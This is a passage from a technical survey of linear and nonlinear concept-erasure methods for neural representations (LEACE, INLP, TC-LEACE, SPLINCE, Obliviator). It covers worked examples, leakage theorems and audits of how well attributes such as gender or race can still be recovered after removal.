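A second result uses accuracy instead of information. If the two attribute values are equally common and no linear classifier exceeds 50% accuracy by more than ε, then a binary linear classifier's share of positive decisions can differ between the groups by at most 2ε. For the edited four points, ε is 0.3, and the shares of 80% and 20% differ by 0.6, which is the maximum. A check for equal decisions should therefore measure the accuracy of thresholded scores as well as the loss.

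With more than two classes the protection can fail completely. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell's example has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the attribute the same in opposite quadrants and different in neighbouring ones. Put equal shares of the data at these positions:

| Position | Attribute |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | +1 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | −1 |

Both class means are (0, 0), and no threshold on a linear score predicts the attribute in more than 75% of cases. But a four-class softmax classifier whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants can identify the quadrant of every point. A second classifier can then predict the attribute perfectly by learning which value goes with each quadrant. The four scores are linear functions of the vector, so their averages are the same for both attribute values. The second classifier can still recover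 the attribute because choosing the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell generalise this to any arrangement in which linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain a single attribute value. They also trained softmax classifiers to leak gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, after RLACE had removed gender linearly. With four to eight classes, the classifiers' labels revealed almost all the information about gender. This shows that leaky classifiers exist, but an ordinary profession classifier may leak much less. The last layer of a language model is a softmax over tens of thousands of words, so it may still be able to use an attribute after linear removal, even though the layer is linear.

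### Examples that share a task label

A hospital might want to share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can train a classifier for collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so anyone can guess who had one from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues call this imputation, and they distinguish it from conditional leakage, the information about the attribute that remains among examples with the same task label. Only conditional leakage gives the recipient information about the tube beyond what can be guessed from the diagnosis.

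After LEACE, anyone who knows the task label of one of the four points can still recover its attribute with a single threshold on the edited task coordinate. Among the examples with task label +1, that coordinate is 0.4 if z = +1 and 1.6 if z = −1.

He and colleagues prove that such leakage is unavoidable under two conditions: the labels are associated, and the edited vectors still contain a linear signal for the task. Measure the association by

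β = P(y = +1 | z = +1) − P(y = +1 | z = −1),

which is zero when the labels are independent. Now suppose that a linear task score s has no conditional leakage in its averages. Its average is then m₊ for all examples with task label +1, whatever their attribute, and m₋ for all those with task label −1. The group z = +1 has a different mix of task labels from the group z = −1, so the average scores of the two groups differ by

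E[s | z = +1] − E[s | z = −1] = β(m₊ − m₋).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, m₊ must equal m₋, so the average score is the same for both task labels. So when the labels are associated, any edit that achieves linear guardedness both overall and within each task label must also remove the linear task signal.

The same conflict arises with a stronger form of removal, which makes the whole vector statistically independent of the attribute so that nonlinear classifiers cannot recover it either. He and colleagues prove that if β is not zero and the vector still carries information about the task, it must also carry information about the attribute among examples with the same task label. Researchers on fair classification already knew of this incompatibility, but the linear version is new and applies to LEACE, mean projection and every other method that achieves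 linear guardedness.

β = 0 does not guarantee safety either. If y and z are independent fair coin tosses and the vector records only whether they match, the vector alone is useless for predicting z, but together with y it determines z. LEACE removes only one direction for an attribute with two values. If the attribute's direction among examples with one task label isn't parallel to its direction among the other examples, at least one of the two remains, whatever β is.

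### The cost for the main task

Guardedness also shifts a linear task score in one group relative to the other. Suppose the average scores for the two task labels differ by d within each group. Guardedness requires both groups to have the same overall average score, so the scores in the group z = +1 must move down by βd relative to the other group. In the example, β = 0.6 and d = 2, so the shift is 1.2.

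The shift brings the common points, which follow the correlation, closer together. Their task coordinates move from 1 and −1 to 0.4 and −0.4, so the distance between them falls from d to (1 − β)d. The rare points move further apart. A linear classifier can still separate the four exact points by task label, but the shift would affect its performance on noisy data. With normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to each score, the shift would lower the chance of ranking a common example with task label +1 above a common example with task label −1 from 92% to 71%. Common pairs outnumber rare ones, so the classifier's overall task performance would usually fall too.

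A nonlinear classifier may avoid this loss because it can still use other features of the distribution when the averages are equal. But a nonlinear attacker can also use such features to recover the attribute.

### A ceiling for inference from the task label

To tell imputation from conditional leakage, we need to know how well the task label alone predicts the attribute. He and colleagues measure this by AUROC. Draw one example with z = +1 and one with z = −1, and rank them by task label. Write π₁ and π₀ for the shares of the two groups with task label +1. The ranking is right with probability π₁(1 − π₀), wrong with probability (1 − π₁)π₀, and otherwise a tie, which counts as one half. The AUROC is therefore

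½ + ½[π₁(1 − π₀) − (1 − π₁)π₀] = ½ + β/2.

If β is negative, reversing the ranking gives ½ + |β|/2, so this is the highest value achievable from the task label whether β is positive or negative. When both labels are balanced, β equals 2κ − 1, and for κ of at least 0.5 the maximum equals the label agreement κ. In the four-point example it is 0.8.

If the vector contains no information about the attribute beyond the task label, no score computed from it can have an AUROC above the ceiling, however complex the score. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but an AUROC below it does not rule leakage out. After LEACE, the best linear score on the four points has an AUROC of 0.64, below the ceiling of 0.8. Yet among examples with the same task label, ranking by the negative of the task coordinate gives an AUROC of 1. An auditor who tested linear attackers and compared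 them with the ceiling might miss this leakage and conclude that the vectors add nothing to the task label.

The reason is that most pairs in the overall AUROC combine examples with different task labels, and the same ranking usually puts those pairs in the wrong order. A strong association makes this worse, because pairs that share a task label have a combined weight of at most 1 − |β|. He and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the AUROC separately for each task label and giving the attacker that label.

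### Choosing what to remove and what to keep

TC-LEACE, the method of He and colleagues, aims for guardedness within each task label instead of overall guardedness. With two task labels and a two-valued attribute, it computes the covariance between the representation and the attribute once for each task label, then removes the resulting directions, at most two, with the LEACE formula. Fitting requires the task and attribute labels of every example, but it produces a single edit that can be applied to new vectors without their task labels.

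Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep the aim of LEACE and add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest edit that satisfies both

P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y).

The edited vectors then have zero covariance with the attribute and exactly the same covariance with the task label as before. This is possible as long as the two covariances don't point in the same direction. With more than two classes, the subspaces they span must not overlap after rescaling. The table compares the three methods on the four points.

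| Task label y | Attribute label z | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (0.4, −0.4) | (0.625, 0.125) | (1, 0.2) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1.6, 1.6) | (−2.5, −0.5) | (−1, −0.2) |
| −1 | −1 | (−0.4, 0.4) | (−0.625, −0.125) | (−1, −0.2) |
| +1 | −1 | (1.6, −1.6) | (2.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.2) |

After TC-LEACE, examples with the same task label have identical vectors, so conditional leakage is zero for every kind of classifier. This stronger result is due to the simplicity of the dataset, as the guarantee covers only linear scores on the fitting data. The task labels are still 2 apart along the first coordinate, so an ordinary linear probe can infer the task label and use it to predict the attribute with 80% accuracy. If erasure were judged by whether a probe fails, TC-LEACE would look worse than LEACE. He et al. consider this remaining accuracy acceptable because anyone allowed to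 know the diagnosis is also allowed to draw conclusions from it. It might not be acceptable in a hiring system that should treat men and women alike.

TC-LEACE resembles the variant of INLP that trains each probe within a single task class, but it has a closed formula and a proof. It needs enough examples of every combination of labels. If very few patients without a collapsed lung have a chest tube, the estimated direction for that task label will be poor, and more of the attribute will remain in new data. TC-LEACE can also damage the main task if the directions it removes overlap with the task signal. When the labels are nearly independent, it may remove two directions where LEACE would remove one, with little benefit.

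SPLINCE does not reduce conditional leakage. It keeps the linear task signal and achieves overall guardedness, so the incompatibility theorem applies to it, and the attribute still separates the examples within each task label. Its first coordinates in the table are those of LEACE multiplied by 1.5625. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if one retrains a linear model on the edited vectors without regularisation, because an invertible linear map turns one set of edited vectors into the other. The amount of linear task information that survives therefore depends on which directions the projection removes, not on where it places the points.

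The positions of the edited points do matter if the layers above the edit stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model, or if retraining penalises large weights. In the example, LEACE changes the covariance with the task label from (1, 0.2) to (0.64, −0.64), so a frozen classifier receives a second feature whose covariance with the label has changed sign. SPLINCE leaves both values unchanged. But Holstege and colleagues only conjecture that the information a task needs lies in the directions that covary with its label, and they have no theory of when preserving this covariance improves performance. Because preserving it takes priority over keeping the edit small, SPLINCE can distort the vectors considerably, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network.

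## Removal from models whose features are known

When a main-task classifier gets worse after a removal, either the classifier was using the attribute or the removal damaged something else. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by starting with a clean classifier, one that does not use attribute-derived features. A sound removal method should leave that classifier's predictions unchanged. Kumar and colleagues recommend this test as a sanity check for every removal method. INLP and adversarial removal both failed it in their experiments.

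### Making a clean classifier

Kumar and colleagues used three collections of real text and one that they generated themselves.

| Dataset | Main task | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race |
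| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

The removal experiments used 10,000 examples from each real dataset and 1,000 artificial sentences, with a fifth of each set kept for testing. κ was varied as in the probing experiments. For the real text, RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the main task. Each artificial sentence was represented by the sum of its words' GloVe vectors, which were kept fixed.

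The tests of INLP used a main classifier trained on examples with a single value of the attribute: sentence pairs without negation, tweets by women, or tweets whose labels marked the author as white. Such training neither rewards nor penalizes use of the attribute. A network fine-tuned without negation might still respond to "never" in some arbitrary way, so it is only an assumption that the classifier doesn't use the attribute on real text.

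Kumar and colleagues used artificial text to check whether a classifier uses an attribute, in this case sentence length. Each sentence consists of ten random words, and the long sentences also contain the word "pad" ten times, so adding or deleting the pads changes only the length. They measured how much this changes the probability that the classifier assigns to its prediction, and called the result ΔProb. A clean classifier, meaning one that does not use sentence length, has a ΔProb of zero.

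### The spuriousness score

Nobody can change the gender of a tweet's author while leaving the rest of the tweet as it was, so for real text Kumar and colleagues propose an indirect measure. It uses only the minority group, the examples on which the two labels disagree. A classifier that relies on the attribute will tend to get these wrong. The spuriousness score compares its accuracy there with that of a clean classifier:

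ψ = |1 − (classifier's minority accuracy) / (clean classifier's minority accuracy)|.

In a set of 1,000 sentence pairs with κ = 0.8, contradiction and negation are both present or both absent in 800 pairs, and the other 200 form the minority group. A clean classifier might be right on 80% of each group, and another on 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority. The second classifier has higher overall accuracy, 88% against 80%, but its spuriousness score is |1 − 0.6/0.8| = 0.25, compared with 0 for the clean classifier.

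A poor score can reflect either reliance on the attribute or general damage to the classifier. If a removal method reduced the clean classifier to guessing, its minority accuracy would be 50% and its score 0.375, worse than the score of the classifier that uses negation. One should therefore read the score together with the accuracy on the majority group. Computing the score also requires attribute labels for the test examples and a clean classifier for comparison. The clean classifier's accuracy may be low for unrelated reasons, such as its smaller training set.

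On the artificial text, Kumar and colleagues could compare the score with ΔProb. After adversarial removal, the two had a correlation of 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 0.95 when 30% were. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each correlation was probably computed from only about six data points, judging by the reported p-values (0.04 and 0.003).

### INLP on clean classifiers

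Kumar and colleagues froze the encoder and the clean classifier, then ran about 20 rounds of INLP, training a new probe each round. On the artificial text, main-task accuracy fell to chance (50%) at every κ, and it fell sooner when κ was higher. It also fell to chance on MultiNLI and ended below 60% on the two Twitter datasets, in both cases except at κ = 0.5. Amnesic probing would have led to the conclusion that the classifiers used the attribute, which is false because they were clean.

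The probes' accuracy explains the exception. The first probe on the real datasets scored about 50% at κ = 0.5 and close to κ otherwise, as in the probing experiments on MultiNLI. Removing its direction therefore did little harm at κ = 0.5, but at higher κ INLP deleted the main-task feature that the probe was using.

Balanced labels did not give this protection on the artificial text. The encoder there always represents sentence length, because the pads change the sum of the word vectors, so a probe can detect length even at κ = 0.5. Yet within a few rounds, the probes' own spuriousness scores (the same measure with the two labels exchanged) came close to 1 at every κ. Guessing would give a score of about 0.5 if the clean probe is always right. A score near 1 means that the probe gets nearly all minority examples wrong, which happens when it uses the main-task feature instead of the attribute.

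INLP may not need 20 rounds. On MultiNLI at κ = 0.5, its usual stopping rule would have ended it at the start. At κ = 0.8, the rule would not help, because the probe stays above chance for as long as the main-task feature survives. For the artificial text at κ = 0.5, stopping earlier might have made a difference, since the classifier's eventual collapse does not show how it would have behaved when the probe first failed.

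Kumar and colleagues also considered stopping when main-task accuracy first drops. On the artificial text with κ = 0.8, this happened after six or seven rounds. By then ΔProb was about 25%, higher than before removal began, so stopping early produced a classifier that relied more on the attribute. As the theory predicts, the projections had mixed sentence length into the features that the frozen classifier uses.

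Freezing the classifier makes this test harsher than ordinary use, because Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer after the projection. When Kumar and colleagues retrained the main classifier after every round, the damage was smaller but still large, since retraining can adjust to features that have moved but cannot recover what a projection has deleted. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for κ above 0.8 on the three datasets they report (the artificial text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE), and ΔProb at the first drop was about 10% instead of 25%.

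The theory suggests that the vectors should shrink towards zero, but on real text they got shorter without vanishing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's vectors also contain features that are unrelated to the attribute and would not have helped the probes. Main-task accuracy can thus fall to chance while much of the vector remains.

### Adversarial removal

To test adversarial removal, Kumar and colleagues trained the encoder, the main classifier and a linear adversary together. They tried adversary strengths λ from 0.00001 to 2 and chose the one that worked best. On MultiNLI, the resulting classifiers had lower spuriousness scores than classifiers trained without an adversary, but the scores stayed well above zero at every strength. On the Twitter datasets, the adversary made no significant difference.

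The adversary's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling near κ instead of reaching 50%. Even perfect removal of the attribute would leave the accuracy near κ, because the encoder has to keep the main-task feature. As in the proof, an encoder that still contained the attribute could give the same accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues then started the method from a clean classifier, which they had trained at κ = 0.5 for 6 rounds on MultiNLI and 20 on the artificial text. Its spuriousness score was low at first but rose on both datasets once adversarial training began on data with correlated labels. On the artificial text, ΔProb also rose when κ was high.

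The result on artificial text is better evidence than the MultiNLI result that the adversary itself can push a classifier towards the attribute. In both cases, the labels became correlated at the same time as the adversary was introduced. On MultiNLI, ordinary training on correlated data gives even higher spuriousness scores than adversarial training, so the new data alone could explain the rise. On the artificial text, ordinary training on the same correlated data left the score at zero, while adversarial training raised it. Even there, the effect appeared only after Kumar and colleagues had flipped 10% or 30% of the labels at random, and stronger dropout reduced it.

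### Evidence from later models

RoBERTa and GloVe are old, and Kumar and colleagues repeated the real-text tests only with BERT, which is older than RoBERTa, finding a similar pattern. Later work has mostly tested parts of the explanation or reused the measures, rather than running INLP on a clean classifier in a current language model.

Later work supports the claim about probes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but are not necessary for it, even with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) fitted logistic probes to two language models and measured their sensitivity to a nuisance attribute. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, raising the training correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increased sensitivity from about 0 to 0.63 in one model and from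 about 0.13 to 0.83 in the other. Erasing the nuisance attribute lowered sensitivity at 0.9 to 0.14 and 0.34, respectively. The estimated change in how well the probes predicted their target was below 0.01, so their scores on that target would hardly have revealed the problem. The effect varied widely, though, and on one set of Amazon reviews sensitivity was at most 0.04 even at a correlation of 0.9.

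*MPSelectTune* (Nag, Das and colleagues, 2026) used the spuriousness score to evaluate LLaMA and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its method fine-tunes the model against an attribute such as gender instead of editing the model's vectors, so it does not repeat the INLP test. *SAEBench* (2025) starts with a linear probe deliberately trained to pick up both profession and gender, then switches off between 5 and 500 units of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, few of them active at once. If those units isolate gender, the probe should become better at predicting profession. The benchmark scores the signal that should remain, so a method that deletes too much could not pass by making the gender signal disappear.

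Two of the three SPLINCE researchers had earlier proposed a remedy for the tilted probe. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) fit classifiers for the attribute and the main task together, and require their weight vectors to be perpendicular. The four-point example shows why this can help. If the attribute classifier uses the tilted direction (0.5, 0.5), the task classifier has to use a multiple of (0.5, −0.5), which gives the common points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) the same score of zero although their task labels differ. The directions (0, 1) and (1, 0) satisfy the constraint and classify everything correctly. Holstege and colleagues report that their method separated the attribute from the main task better than existing methods on two image datasets and MultiNLI. The method assumes that the two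 sets of features occupy perpendicular directions, or at least that enough of each set does.

### Two features on one axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a model in which that assumption fails as badly as possible. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input x has 16 entries, each of which stands for one feature. A feature is absent (zero) 90% of the time and otherwise has a size between 0.2 and 1. The model computes

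h = Ex and x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b),

where h has only four entries and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Sixteen features have to share four dimensions. Each column of E is the direction that one feature adds to h, so the researchers know exactly what every feature contributes.

They chose the columns for two features, A and B, to be exact opposites, e_A = −e_B. Their combined contribution is e_B(x_B − x_A), so a vector on the e_B side of the axis suggests B and a vector on the opposite side suggests A. ReLU cuts off negative values, so the output for each feature can respond to its own side alone. The arrangement loses some information from the start, because A alone at size 0.3 makes the same contribution as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3.

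Samanta and colleagues then tried to remove B from 30 such models. The table shows how well each model's output for B detects the presence of B (AUROC), and the mean squared error of its output for A.

| Intervention | AUROC for B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Projecting out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Retraining only U and b to keep B's output small | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

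LEACE removed B and more than doubled the error on A. Always outputting zero would give an expected error of about 0.041, so the edited models' output for A was useless. A and B occur independently, so correlated labels cannot be the cause. Independence also means that the covariance between h and the presence of B points along e_B. LEACE has to send that direction to zero, and this removes e_A too because it lies on the same line. SPLINCE could not prevent this, because it requires the covariance of h with A and the covariance of h with B to point in different directions.

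This doesn't contradict the guarantee of LEACE, which promises nothing about a second feature. The exact conflict also requires exactly opposite directions. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, some linear edit can delete B and preserve A whenever |ρ| is below 1, but it must stretch certain vectors by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²).

That factor is 2.3 for ρ = −0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = −0.99, so when the axes nearly coincide, the edit amplifies any noise in those directions.

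The removal in the last row of the table left B detectable in h, although B's output no longer detects B and A is unharmed. E did not change, so h still contains everything it did before, and a linear probe on h detects B with an AUROC of 0.867. When Samanta and colleagues reset only the bias of B's output to its earlier value, the AUROC of that output went back up to 0.820. Before the reset, the signal was still present but below the threshold at which ReLU lets it through.

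### When the encoder can change

The outcome was different when they also trained E. They measured how well three probes could detect B from h: a linear probe, boosted decision trees, and boosted decision trees with random noise added to h. The noise was a tenth of h's original typical size.

| What they trained | Length of e_B | Linear probe | Trees | Trees with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U and b only | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
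| E as well | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Afterwards, the 15 other outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The same, with B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

With E trainable, B's contribution shrank to about a hundredth of its length and the linear probe fell almost to chance, but the trees still reached an AUROC of 0.722. Sparsity probably explains much of the trees' score. About a fifth of inputs (0.9¹⁵) contain none of the 15 other features, and the vector for such an input is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A probe that could recognise only this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.69. Noise hides differences this small, which fits the fall to 0.502.

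Someone who receives the vectors at full precision can therefore still learn something about B, but these probes recover almost nothing from a noisy version. Samanta and colleagues describe the noise as a stress test and the tree analysis as exploratory, and a different classifier might recover more about B.

The third row shows that the model can lose most of B without any training against it. Starting from the models in the first row, Samanta and colleagues trained only the 15 other outputs, and B's contribution shrank just as much. B is independent of the other features, so for their outputs it is pure noise. If v is the direction that B adds to h, and the rest of the model stays fixed and responds linearly, B adds

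(σ²/n) vᵀHv

to the average error of the other outputs. Here σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how strongly those outputs react to each direction. Gradient descent lowers this error by shrinking v wherever the other outputs react to it. A feature that correlates with the others can help to predict them, and then training may preserve it. The attributes that people most want to remove are usually of this second kind.

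The last row shows that a linear probe can be a misleading measure of how much of an attribute remains. B was absent from the training inputs, so its column e_B could not change, but the linear probe's AUROC on new inputs still fell from 0.867 to 0.702, while the trees' performance hardly changed. Training had changed the columns of the other features, which made B harder to pick out with a weighted sum.

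A model this small can show what is possible, such as whether training the other outputs is enough to weaken a feature, but not how often large networks behave this way. Because the researchers chose the inputs, they could remove B from them and find out which part of the training had weakened it, which nobody can do for gender in a language model. In 1,200 further runs, Samanta and colleagues let the model learn its own directions. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when they occurred independently and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together, so even in the toy model, how often this happens depends heavily on the data. In 30 models with learned directions, the trees' AUROC fell only from 0.904 to 0.777 after suppression with a trainable encoder, and with noise it was still 0.585. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that the same dynamics occur in language models,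 where an attribute such as gender is not a single input entry and rarely occurs independently of everything else.

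## Audits of erased representations by new classifiers

Researchers cannot list every feature in a real language model or image encoder and track each one through a removal, so they test the result with a new classifier. They freeze the edited representation, train the classifier to predict the attribute from it, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. If the classifier does better than guessing, the attribute is still recoverable, even if the probe or adversary used for the removal could no longer predict it.

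The auditor has to decide which kind of classifier to train, which examples to train it on, and whether to give it any input besides the vector. The kind of classifier matters because an audit can reveal only information that its classifier can use. In the autoencoder experiments above, boosted trees detected a feature that a linear probe could barely detect. The examples matter because a classifier may predict the attribute from a correlated main-task feature that the removal was supposed to keep.

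### A new classifier after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg audited adversarial removal in 2018, using tweets labeled with the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were really dialect labels, which an algorithm had assigned from the author's location and the words of the tweet. The two main tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji and whether it mentioned another user. The main-task and attribute labels were uncorrelated (κ = 0.5).

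During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. The table gives accuracies in per cent for encoders trained without and with an adversary.

| Main task | Attribute | Main task, without / with | New classifier, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
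| Sentiment | Race | 67.4 / 64.7 | 64.5 / 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 81.2 / 81.5 | 71.5 / 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 74.7 / 72.5 | 59.4 / 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but the new classifier was still more accurate than guessing in every case. For gender, its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

Elazar and Goldberg found the gap between the two classifiers surprising and checked whether the encoder had overfitted, hiding the attribute only in the training tweets. When they trained new classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute could still be predicted from the encoded training tweets. A new classifier predicted race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. The gap likely arises because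 the adversary learns from vectors that keep changing, while the later classifier learns from fixed ones. Whenever the adversary finds a useful pattern, the next update pushes the encoder to disrupt it.

Stronger adversaries did not always lower the new classifier's accuracy. With five adversaries at once, its accuracy for race on the sentiment task fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could not learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried data in which 80% of one sentiment class and 20% of the other had the same race label, but they trained and tested the new classifier on balanced data so that it could not score well by detecting sentiment. The classifier reached 60.6% after removal with one ordinary adversary, 58.6% with five, and up to 69.4% when a single adversary had a larger hidden layer.

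### Word vectors without their gender direction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) audited two sets of word vectors designed to be free of gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues had subtracted a gender direction, computed from pairs such as "he" and "she", from the vectors of words that are not gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues had trained GloVe vectors so that most of the gender information went into the last entry, which users could drop. Both teams measured success by how strongly word vectors still aligned with a gender direction.

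Gonen and Goldberg selected words that had leaned strongly male or female along the he–she direction in the ordinary vectors, leaving out words such as "mother". They then tested whether the debiased vectors still separated these words:

- K-means clustering sorted 1,000 words into two groups by distance, without using labels.
- A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, a nonlinear classifier that compares each word with its training examples, learned from 1,000 words and predicted the gender of 4,000 others.
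- For a list of professions, they correlated each profession's original lean with the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

| Test | Direction subtracted, before / after | GloVe, ordinary / debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching gender (%) | 99.9 / 92.5 | 100 / 85.6 |
| Accuracy of RBF classifier (%) | 98.25 / 88.88 | 98.65 / 96.53 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 / 0.606 | 0.820 / 0.792 |

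Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so its neighbours still indicate its original gender association.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated these tests on the GloVe vectors after INLP. A linear classifier recovered gender with 54.4% accuracy after they removed ten directions found by INLP, compared with 80.7% after they removed ten directions taken from word pairs like "he" and "she". After all 35 rounds of INLP, clustering also failed to separate the words by gender. The V-measure, which is 100% when clusters match the groups perfectly and 0% when they are unrelated, fell from 100% to 0.31%.

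The RBF classifier did no better than guessing, although a small neural network still recovered gender, as described earlier. An auditor who had tried only the RBF classifier would have concluded that INLP had removed nonlinear information too. The neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the remaining correlation need not reflect a remaining gender feature. For example, "chemist" would have male-leaning neighbours because it is close to other science professions. Removing the correlation entirely might destroy part of the words' meaning.

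### Labels that the projection writes into the data

A projection can also make an attribute recoverable when the original vectors contained no information about it. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) explains this using mean projection, the single-step method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues.

After mean projection, both classes have the same mean, m. Suppose an auditor holds out one example x from a class of n examples and computes the means again. The other class's mean is still m, but the mean of the n − 1 remaining examples in x's own class is

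m − (x − m)/(n − 1).

When an example x is held out, the mean of its class moves from m, the mean both classes share, to the opposite side of m from x. This leaves x closer to the other class's mean than to its own, so a nearest-mean classifier gets it wrong. For example, if a class has points at −2, 0.5 and 1.5 and both class means are 0, holding out −2 moves the mean of its class to 1. The classifier gets every example wrong unless it lies exactly at m, so leave-one-out accuracy is 0%. If the vectors were independent of a balanced attribute, accuracy would be about 50%. The proof uses only the equality of the class means, so it also applies to LEACE.

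Johansson found the same tendency with INLP in reviews labelled positive or negative. Cross-validated accuracy fell to zero almost immediately with word-count vectors, and far below chance after more rounds with BERT vectors. Reversing such predictions would recover the labels. Examples also tended to have a nearest neighbour with the opposite label.

Anti-clustering can even recover the groups without training on any labels. It forms groups whose members are as different from one another as possible, the opposite of ordinary clustering. After INLP, it often reproduced the original labels perfectly, especially when the vectors had many more entries than the dataset had examples. The method does not identify which group has which label, but one known label would settle that. It also worked on random vectors with unrelated labels, so the projection itself must have introduced the information.

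Measures that compare whole groups can miss information that makes the labels recoverable. Johansson computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between two groups' distributions, and it fell from round to round while the labels became easier to reconstruct.

The problem arises when someone fits a projection to a whole dataset and then publishes that dataset. Johansson notes that fitting the projection on separate examples avoids it. But some linear information may then remain in the published vectors, because the projection was not fitted to them. Large datasets reduce both problems, because less linear information remains and the reconstruction works best with few examples.

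### Removal aimed at nonlinear classifiers

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for the stronger form of removal mentioned earlier, which makes the whole vector statistically independent of the attribute. They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n examples, let K contain the similarity of every pair of vectors and L the similarity of every pair of attribute labels. The estimate is

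HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH),

where H is the matrix that subtracts averages. The value is high when examples with similar vectors also tend to have similar labels. If one measures similarity by inner products, HSIC is the squared size of the covariance between vector and attribute, which is zero exactly when the attribute is linearly guarded. With certain nonlinear similarity functions, called characteristic kernels, its value for the full population is zero only if vector and attribute are independent.

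Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute. To preserve other information, the loss also rewards high HSIC with the original vector, with the vector entering this round and, if available, with the main-task label.
2. Find functions of the output that correlate strongly with the information to preserve and have no correlation with functions of the attribute. Their values become the input for the next round.

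After each round, Akbari and colleagues train several nonlinear classifiers to recover the attribute and record the highest accuracy together with the main-task accuracy. The trade-off curve shows how much main-task accuracy falls with each further reduction in the classifiers' highest accuracy. The curve is more informative than its end point, because they continue until the classifiers are about as accurate as always guessing the majority class.

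On fine-tuned BERT vectors, the best of the five methods compared with Obliviator, which included INLP, left race 12 points above chance on the mention task and 13 on the sentiment task, and gender 14 points above chance in biographies. Obliviator came close to chance on all three and kept more main-task accuracy at every level of removal. It lost little accuracy on the two Twitter tasks when it could use the task labels, and more when it could not. Stronger correlation between race and sentiment in the fitting data worsened the trade-off between removal and accuracy.

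Completely removing gender from the vectors of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting profession. Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the trade-off between removing gender and keeping accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however, if the share of women differs between professions, because profession then reveals something about gender.

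Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also penalise HSIC but preserve information differently. Their encoder turns the original vector h into an erased vector r. A decoder then receives r and the attribute z and tries to reconstruct h. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the HSIC between r and z. The decoder gets the attribute separately, so r needs to contain only the rest of the information. (Giving the decoder a different value of z produces a version of h with the attribute changed.)

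The guarantee is that if reconstruction is perfect and r is independent of z, then no other vector computed from h and independent of z retains more information about h. For discrete variables the argument takes three steps:

- I(h; r) = H(r), because h determines r.
- H(r) = H(r | z), because r and z are independent.
- H(r | z) = H(h | z), because once z is known, h and r determine each other.

Any other independent vector r′ has I(h; r′) = H(r′ | z), which cannot exceed H(h | z).

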